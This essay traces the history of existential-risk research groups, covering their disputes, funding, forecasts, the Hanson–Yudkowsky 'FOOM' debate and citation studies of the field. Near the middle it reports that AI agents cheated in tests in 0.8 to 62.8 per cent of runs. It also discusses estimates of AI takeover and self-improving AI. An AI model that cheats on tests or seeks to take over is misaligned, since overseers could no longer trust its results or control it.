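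Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major inventions. They think few people would regard these as similar disasters. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but consider it risky to rely on a single view.

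Toby Ord, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, had tried to avoid this problem. In his book *The Precipice* he defined existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential and left people to decide later, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential was. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to something they have not yet defined. They also suspect that an apparently neutral definition makes the values behind it harder to notice.

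Cremer and Kemp give AI as an example of how values might affect policy. Ord considered AI the greatest risk of the next hundred years, but he recommended research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Researchers in the field seemed more willing to restrict dangerous work in biology. Cremer and Kemp suggest this may be because advanced AI is central to the future that techno-utopians want. In the later book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn of "response risk", the danger that a proposed remedy will do harm.

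They propose studying the causes and probabilities of catastrophe separately from the ethics. They also want a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking. They anticipate the objection that scholars only explore ideas, and answer that these scholars already influence governments. For example, British prime minister Boris Johnson had referred to Ord's work.

A stronger reply starts from Cremer and Kemp's concession that people with very different values would want to avoid extinction. The 2008 survey asked about deaths, so respondents could give AI a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone without accepting Bostrom's idea of human potential. Baum had also argued that most precautions are worthwhile for the sake of people already alive. The criticism is therefore much more convincing when applied to Bostrom's definition than to the high ranking of AI.

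Taking values out of the definition would also have a drawback, because a simple count of deaths would ignore a permanent dictatorship that killed few people. Many critics of transhumanism would surely want to prevent such a dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis can never be completely free of values, and suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject.

Later events complicate their example about AI. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, grew out of the transhumanist movement, yet by April 2026 it was calling for a halt to AI development. Evidently, people can believe in a wonderful technological future and still want to stop a dangerous technology. This does not settle whether Ord gave too little attention to delay when he wrote his book.

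### Where the money went

In February 2014 GiveWell listed seven organisations that worked on catastrophic risks in general, including Bostrom's institute, MIRI, the IEET, the Lifeboat Foundation and Baum's institute. Their budgets totalled a few million dollars a year, while the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which concentrated on climate change, made about $10 million in grants in 2011.

The Cambridge centre where Kemp later worked was one of the seven. The philosopher Huw Price founded it in 2012 with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had also given money to the Singularity Institute. When GiveWell reviewed the field, the centre had a board and one employee and was still applying for grants. Like Bostrom's institute in its early years, it set out to study many risks.

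In 2014 Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area. It too was concerned with several dangers, but its first large donation was for AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records that Elon Musk gave it $10 million to distribute to other researchers. This was several times the annual budget of any group on GiveWell's list. The institute later began a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

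Money from effective altruists had a still larger effect. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given:

- $196 million for work on the risks of AI, although not all of it concerned existential risk;
- $99 million for biosecurity and preparation for pandemics;
- more than $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks.

AI therefore received almost 60 per cent of the total. The 2008 conference participants would probably not have been surprised that it received more than biology, but they might have been more surprised that nanotechnology had almost disappeared.

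AI and molecular manufacturing offered donors very different opportunities. In its review of AI, GiveWell could suggest technical research on making systems reliable, as well as work on law, economics and policy. Its successor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2015 under the newer name of atomically precise manufacturing. It was highly uncertain whether policy research would be effective while experts disagreed about whether the technology was feasible. It also found that academics paid little explicit attention to the subject.

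Later reviewers were unsure whether the technology would make the world more dangerous. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, thought it might never be feasible but expected it to increase wealth and help the environment if it was. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, places it below the most urgent problems. The version of the profile on the Effective Altruism Forum cites one researcher's unstable guess of a 4 to 5 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology will arrive by 2040.

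Some of the old concern about nanotechnology carried over into the argument for prioritizing AI risk. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that a superintelligence might invent molecular manufacturing within days and use it to act in the physical world. If so, people who wanted to prevent a nanotechnology disaster had a reason to work on AI first.

### The forecasts since 2008

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022. It asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people who had made unusually accurate short-term predictions) to estimate various risks and try to persuade one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. The table compares the superforecasters' answers with the 2008 survey and with Ord's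 own estimates. Ord's figures cover about a century and include existential disasters that people would survive.

| Danger | 2008 conference | Ord | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 19% | About 17% | 1% |

AI comes first in every column, but the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that it would cause extinction was less than a tenth of the conference participants' estimate. The superforecasters also ranked nuclear war above an engineered pandemic, the reverse of the 2008 order.

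The new method did not remove the old difficulties. About 42 per cent of the specialists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, so the two groups probably began with different views. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. In a separate survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "one in a thousand" instead of percentages. The wording may influence specialists less, but nobody has shown that it has no effect on them.

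These forecasts are also four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Others expect it to take longer. In a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

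The first step in the Singularity Institute's argument therefore looks much stronger than it did in 2010, and AI's growing role in research supports part of the second. The institute was less accurate about how AI would advance, because it expected progress to depend mainly on new ideas about software, and the leading systems have also needed vast amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter contained a better warning. He feared that researchers would perfect powerful techniques such as neural networks, which today's leading systems use, without being able to understand the results or make them reliably Friendly.

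Karnofsky's expectation that AI would mostly remain a tool has proved less accurate, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks themselves. These agents do not always pursue the goals their users intend. In tests for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan (December 2026) found that models cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs. The results support the worry about goals, but they do not show how likely extinction is, because cheating on a test is very different from trying to kill everyone.

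People who know the field well still disagree about how likely an AI takeover is in the near future. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of one within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Baum considers an imminent takeover unlikely.

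## Did disagreement over priorities hinder communication between the groups?

Nobody seems to have argued in detail that people stopped listening to one another in the 2000s because they ranked the dangers so differently, although some writers have come close. James Hughes warned in 2008 that people who expect a technological apocalypse tend to turn on possible allies. Beard and Torres think that the early researchers' commitment to transhumanism and utilitarianism limited their chances to cooperate with wider communities, but this claim is mainly about relations with outsiders.

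The groups communicated fairly well among themselves, but much less well with specialists in older fields. This judgment rests on whether they answered their critics, shared readers, engaged with each other's work and described opposing views accurately. Poor communication alone would not show that disagreement over priorities was the cause, since people may also fail to talk because they are busy, work in different fields or want money from the same donors. An unresolved argument is not enough to show poor communication, because people can understand each other and still disagree.

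### A comparison with religion

Hughes made his argument in a recorded talk at the 2008 Oxford conference (Hughes (2008), *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*) and in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. His subject was millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one, often after a period of disaster. Some Christian millennialists think people can do nothing to bring this about except save souls while they wait, and others think people must first build a righteous society. Hughes found similar beliefs among Buddhists and Marxists.

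He also found them in predictions of the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that machines more intelligent than people would arrive within 30 years, and Ray Kurzweil expected the Singularity in 2045. In Kurzweil's version, people who adopt the technology early enough merge with superintelligent machines, which some people call the "Techno-rapture", after the Christian belief that God will rescue the righteous before the end. The roboticist Hans Moravec also predicted a kind of damnation, in which machines might eat humans who stayed on Earth too long.

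Hughes listed four errors: too much optimism, too much pessimism, a fatalistic belief that nothing people do will matter, and a messianic belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. Yudkowsky's argument that one careful team might determine the future is an obvious candidate for the fourth error, although Hughes mostly discussed other people. Hughes thought all four errors lead people to undervalue ordinary politics.

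He did not claim that a forecast must be wrong because it resembles a prophecy. Fear of the apocalypse was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis, and some individuals do change history. Such fear can also be useful. In the years before 2000, companies and governments around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars, partly out of apocalyptic anxiety, to correct old software that stored years as two digits and might have failed when the date changed. Many analysts believe this work prevented serious failures.

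The chapter's most relevant point for communication is Hughes's argument that millennialists divide people into those who share their belief and those who don't, and may consider a rival version of the belief more dangerous than open hostility. He wrote that demonising people who deviate can "unnecessarily alienate potential allies", and gave terrorist groups as the extreme case.

Hughes reported that most believers in the Singularity "angrily reject" comparisons with religion and insist that they rely only on reason and science. Others took the comparisons better. Kurzweil had published a picture of himself holding a street prophet's sign, and the futurist John Smart often compared his own ideas with those of the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Hughes is a critic describing his opponents' reactions, so his account of their anger calls for some caution. But their irritation would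 be understandable, because he said openly that he was not trying to assess the evidence for rapid technological change, and showing that an argument sounds religious doesn't show which of its premises is false.

The criticism appeared openly in a book that Bostrom helped to edit, alongside two chapters by Yudkowsky. The Oxford conference included a second talk on the same theme. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's abstracts, Steve Rayner argued in that talk that modern fears of catastrophe are presented as scientific but have much in common with traditional prophecies of doom, which usually come with a demand for moral reform.

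### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel's quarrel with the Singularity Institute was more personal, because its view implied that his own attempt to build a general AI would probably kill everyone if it succeeded. In an October 2010 essay, which the IEET republished, he criticised what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction.

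He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, and pieced one together from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
- Once a machine is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast.
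- If it does, the result will probably be fatal unless its designers have proved it Friendly in advance.

Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He considered human values robust, because they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He accepted that a machine might improve itself very fast, but thought this unlikely until it had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual, which would presumably give people some warning.

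He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. It would depend on current physics, which might be wrong, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. His GOLEM design might lead to a provably safe machine, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He wanted researchers to build simpler systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

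This plan assumes that early machines would be safe to study and that their behaviour would show what later ones would do. The Singularity Institute rejected both assumptions. The two sides disagreed about AI itself, and Goertzel described the institute's position well enough for a reader to see where they differed.

The discussion around the essay was much worse. Goertzel had recently blogged about his project, and people influenced by the institute had filled the comments with hopes that it would fail. One wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Others sent him similar messages privately. He replied, only half joking, that anyone who delayed beneficial AI was killing his grandmother, since AI might cure human diseases.

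These comments are the best example of what Hughes had warned about, but Goertzel thought that the person who made the Holocaust remark was probably not directly connected with the institute. Goertzel was on good terms with the institute. He still advised it, and he sat with its president, Michael Vassar, on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation. He also praised the Singularity Summits for inviting speakers who strongly disagreed with their hosts.

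Priorities did affect their work together. The institute had helped pay for the start of OpenCog, Goertzel's AI project, but its involvement shrank after Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson. When the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up his title as director of research. OpenCog was the only research he had directed there, and he called the arrangement ordinary for a small new organisation. The two sides kept talking after the partnership ended. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began a long public discussion by listing what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

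Goertzel also noticed that the Scary Idea could justify secrecy. Anyone who fully accepted it should not publish theories of how to build a general AI, because other people might use them. This is probably the most direct way a view about priorities could restrict communication, but he gave no example of research that the institute had withheld.

He claimed that Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil rejected the Scary Idea too. He was right about Hanson but may have exaggerated Bostrom's disagreement, since Bostrom was already writing the book that became *Superintelligence*.

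### Complaints from inside LessWrong

Some critics of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) were members of its own community. In August 2010 a LessWrong member, XiXiDu, posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which asked how an ordinary reader could judge the danger of AI when each estimate seemed to depend on several others. XiXiDu did not want to take Yudkowsky's word for it. The post received more than 500 comments.

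Another member, multifoliaterose, wrote a series of posts that month. One of them, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), argued that the institute should pay more attention to public relations because its statements were driving away the people it most needed to interest. Part of the problem was how Yudkowsky spoke about the importance of his own work. One reader defended him by asking what else he could say when people he asked for donations wanted to know whether his work was the best use of their money.

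A more sympathetic reader of *Existential Risk and Public Relations* called its main point "if anything, an understatement". This reader should have been easy to win over, since they enjoyed LessWrong, did not care much about academic respectability and had come to take technological risks seriously. Another reader knew from long experience that most people on the site were sane, but would otherwise have suspected something cranky.

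Multifoliaterose then questioned the priority of AI itself in *Other Existential Risks* (2010). The author had found no detailed explanation of why to expect runaway AI soon, and was not convinced that it deserved more attention than other dangers. In reply, one commenter thought that war and economic collapse were much more pressing. Another argued that AI was the best cause for an extra donation because so few people worked on it. A third said that organisations of people and computers were already more intelligent than any human and already a threat to humanity, and gave LessWrong and the Singularity Institute as examples.

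One reader had expected a discussion of nuclear war, pandemics and environmental collapse, and complained that most of the post was about whether to believe the Singularity Institute. The critics and defenders were partly arguing about different questions, because debate over which danger was greatest kept turning into debate over whom to trust.

At the end of September, multifoliaterose admitted in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that the series was in one sense a failure, because it had criticised the institute's public relations without enough attention to how the criticism itself would sound. In 2014 multifoliaterose added that the first post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed.

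The posts are good evidence of friction between the institute and people who might have supported it, but weaker evidence of a barrier between groups, because the critics got hundreds of replies and were writing on a site that the institute's main writer had started. In one discussion, a member mentioned trying to calm an argument between people from the IEET and the Singularity Institute. That dispute was between groups, but it was about relations with the public and academics, not about which risk should take priority.

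### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky are the best evidence that people in this circle could disagree deeply and keep talking. In November and December 2008 they argued about AI in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Both believed that machines might eventually do everything people can, and that economic growth could then become vastly faster. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could "go FOOM", meaning that it would start small but improve its machine so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world.

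Yudkowsky argued that people had improved their tools, knowledge and institutions for thousands of years but had never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away when each splitting atom caused, on average, fewer than one other atom to split, but it kept growing once the physicists raised the average very slightly above one.

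A simplified calculation shows why the point mattered so much. Suppose that an AI's first improvement is worth one unit, and that each improvement leads to another worth *k* times as much. If *k* is below one, the total can never exceed:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.5, the machine gains two units in total, and with *k* at 0.9 it gains ten. With *k* at 1.1 there is no limit, and after 50 rounds it has gained more than 1,100. A small difference in *k* separates a modest success from an explosion, but nobody had a way to measure *k*, and it might change once the easiest improvements had run out.

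Hanson, an economist, started from the history of economic growth, which had sped up enormously twice before, when people took up farming and then industry. Neither change allowed one village or one factory to take over the world, because other people copied the new methods or traded with those who had them. He expected the next change to follow the same pattern, and thought it would probably come from software copies of human brains.

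He illustrated his doubts with an imaginary company called UberTool, which used its own tools to make better tools and promised investors that it would soon dominate the economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped in the 1960s that his team could use its inventions to become steadily better at inventing. The team produced remarkable things but never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed the team's brains, so the improvements only weakly increased its ability to invent more.

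| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a mind powerful? | A large store of knowledge and many separate skills | The basic design, where a few insights could matter enormously |
| What is the best guide? | Earlier jumps in economic growth | The evolution of human intelligence, and what changes when a mind can redesign itself |
| How fast would things move? | The whole economy might double in weeks or months | One machine might overtake everyone in weeks or even hours |
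| Who would gain power? | Many competing people and firms | Probably the first project to succeed |

The last row shows why the argument mattered for priorities. If Yudkowsky was right, the goals of the first such machine would determine almost everything, and designing them well was the most urgent task. Hanson's view implied that many people would have time to adjust, and that laws, property and trade would matter more than the design of any one machine.

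They also disagreed about what counted as a good argument. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists and other researchers had already tested on many cases, and distrusted the new ones Yudkowsky had devised. Yudkowsky thought economic models were a poor guide here because they had only described a world run by human brains. Evidence that impressed one of them therefore seemed irrelevant to the other, which made it hard for either to persuade the other.

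Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his view much. Hanson still thought a sudden takeover by one machine was unlikely, and Yudkowsky still expected it. They debated the question again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where the audience was closely divided both before and after. By Hanson's count, the vote favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. In 2013 the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, published the exchange as a book that included Hanson's side.

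The debate is only one case, and the two men were friends who already shared a blog. But their disagreement about the most important premise in the case for prioritizing AI led to a detailed exchange, because each had to explain assumptions that his usual readers might not have questioned.

### One term with several meanings

The groups' vocabulary could cause misunderstandings even where they agreed. Seth Baum put "global catastrophic risk" in his institute's name, but the term had no fixed threshold. Baum had once taken it to start at 10 million deaths, yet he and Tony Barrett later treated all global catastrophes as equally severe. That assumption is reasonable if the term covers only the ruin of civilisation, but not if it also covers an epidemic that kills 10 million people and ends within two years.

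The apparent difference in priorities between the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute came partly from the first group's name. Baum accepted the argument that the size of the future makes preventing extinction especially important, but a donor in 2011 could easily have concluded from the name that his institute gave extinction less priority than Bostrom's did.

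"Existential risk" has become a more confusing term than "global catastrophic risk". Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found that writers use "existential risk" in many other senses, and had to remove papers about, for example, the risk an illness poses to a single patient. Nearly everyone who writes about "global catastrophic risk", they found, means roughly what Bostrom and Cirkovic meant. Other communities prefer words such as "polycrisis" or "global systemic risk" for similar ideas, so a researcher who searches for one term can miss much of the relevant work.

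### What the citations show

Jehn and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of the field's publications. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document that mentioned either term, and found 3,437. They then measured how similar the documents were using bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as related if they cite the same works.

Some works are so famous that almost everyone cites them, so a shared reference counts for less if it is common. If 100 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, two papers that both cite it gain a link of only 1/100 from it. If they are the only two that cite some obscure report, they gain 1/2. A computer program then sorted the documents into clusters with strong links. The researchers read titles and abstracts, discarded clusters on unrelated subjects, and reviewed 1,105 documents in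 ten clusters:

- foundations of the field;
- artificial intelligence;
- climate change;
- governance;
- pandemics;
- transhumanism;
- global resilience and food security;
- risk management and mitigation;
- reasoning and risk;
- emerging biotechnologies.

All ten clusters shared at least some references. The foundations cluster overlapped most with those on AI and climate change, which suggests that people who study different dangers draw on shared ideas. Baum wrote more of the papers in the foundations cluster than anyone else, and the cluster also includes Bostrom's 2002 paper. If the institutes in New York and Oxford had developed separate literatures, Baum's work would probably have been in a different cluster from Bostrom's paper.

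Jehn and colleagues report that a small group of authors produced most of the documents in the foundations cluster, and even more of those in the food security cluster. The most prolific authors overall were Baum and Dave Denkenberger, who worked on food supplies after disasters. About 75 per cent of the authors were men, including all ten of the most productive. Authors in Britain and the United States contributed around 60 per cent of the publications.

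There are also some signs of separation. About half of the documents found in the search had no useful link to the main network, including several well-known criticisms of the field, such as Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*. Critics may draw on different books from the people they criticise, which would suggest separate conversations. But a paper by Cirkovic, who is as central to the field as anyone, was also unconnected, so some of the gap probably comes from missing reference lists in the catalogue.

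The study can't show much about the years before 2011. Jehn and colleagues found only about ten documents a year around 2010, compared with more than 150 in 2023, so the clusters mostly reflect later work. The search could not find papers that used neither term, and "global catastrophic risk" was not in general use before 2008. It also missed most blogs and forums. A count of academic references leaves out communication such as the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the 500 comments on XiXiDu's post and Goertzel's essay. Two authors who cite the same papers may also never have communicated.

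### Money, reputation and a shortage of people

Competition for funding could plausibly explain the tension instead. The groups had little money, and some sought support from the same small circle of technology entrepreneurs. But in the clearest example, competition led to more communication, when Bostrom replied frankly and publicly to Kaj Sotala's comparison of the Oxford and Singularity institutes. Beard and Torres suggest that researchers may later have kept quiet about their criticisms of effective altruism for fear of losing their funders. This could be a serious problem, but it would mainly have arisen after effective altruists became the field's largest funders.

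Fear for academic reputation explains more of the distance between the groups than disagreement over priorities does. It was the reason for the IEET's neutral name and probably for Oxford's disclaimer on LessWrong. Bostrom's staff needed publications that a philosophy faculty would respect, so they had good reason to be careful about appearing too close to a group whose supporters compared AI researchers to mass murderers. But this caution mostly affected how the groups presented themselves to others. Oxford researchers kept writing for Overcoming Bias and attending the same events as Yudkowsky.

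The groups also published in different places. Yudkowsky wrote mostly for the internet, Bostrom's staff for journals and academic presses, and Baum for risk analysts. Jehn and colleagues cite a survey that found that only a small fraction of AI safety research appeared in conventional academic outlets. No journal covered the whole field. *Futures* published many of the foundational papers and *AI & Society* many of those on AI, so a reader of only one would have missed a good deal.

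How people came to the field also affected their priorities. A researcher at the Oxford institute, answering questions on LessWrong, said they were more worried about AI than most colleagues there and about as worried as people at the Singularity Institute. The researcher suspected this was because they had come to the institute through an interest in AI, whereas others had come through different subjects. Spending so much time on LessWrong probably added to the effect. On this account, the places where people talked helped to form their disagreements, so at least some of the influence ran from communication to disagreement rather than the other way round.

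The groups' small size may best explain what they failed to do. Bostrom's institute had only a few researchers, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was essentially two people. Nobody had time to reply carefully to every rival argument, so a missing reply is poor evidence of hostility. Their size also made informal contact easy, because almost everyone knew everyone else and several people worked for more than one group.

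### The specialists outside

The barrier between the new groups and established specialists was higher. Researchers had studied nuclear war since 1945 and had their own journals, institutes and meetings. Jehn and colleagues were surprised to find no cluster on nuclear war and very little on asteroids or ecosystem collapse. They attribute the gap on asteroids to the low chance of an impact soon and the similarity of its effects to those of a super-eruption or a nuclear winter. They suggest that nuclear war and ecosystem collapse already had large research communities before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk, so specialists in them probably had little reason to adopt the new vocabulary. Dangers that people began discussing more recently, such as AI, were more likely to become part of the new field.

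The priorities clearly differ. AI accounts for about a quarter of the field's publications each year. Jehn and colleagues also cite a search of the United Nations' digital library in which 69 per cent of references to threats to human existence concerned nuclear war. But the nuclear literature was separate long before Bostrom or Yudkowsky set their priorities, so those priorities can't have caused the original division and at most made it harder to overcome.

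Beard and Torres make a good case that the early researchers' values hindered communication between the groups. They argue that most academics and most of the public will find a field absurd if it seems to aim at filling space with enhanced descendants of humanity. They add that outsiders are generally sceptical of anthropic arguments, which many people in the field accept. An expert on uranium smuggling, for example, might reasonably have wondered how these ideas were relevant to securing uranium.

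Specialists came to the 2008 conference, and several wrote chapters for the book, whose subject was broad enough that they did not have to share Bostrom's view of the future. Keeping them involved afterwards was difficult because they had careers elsewhere and the groups had no money to employ them. The follow-up meeting in California that November drew mostly people who already knew one another.
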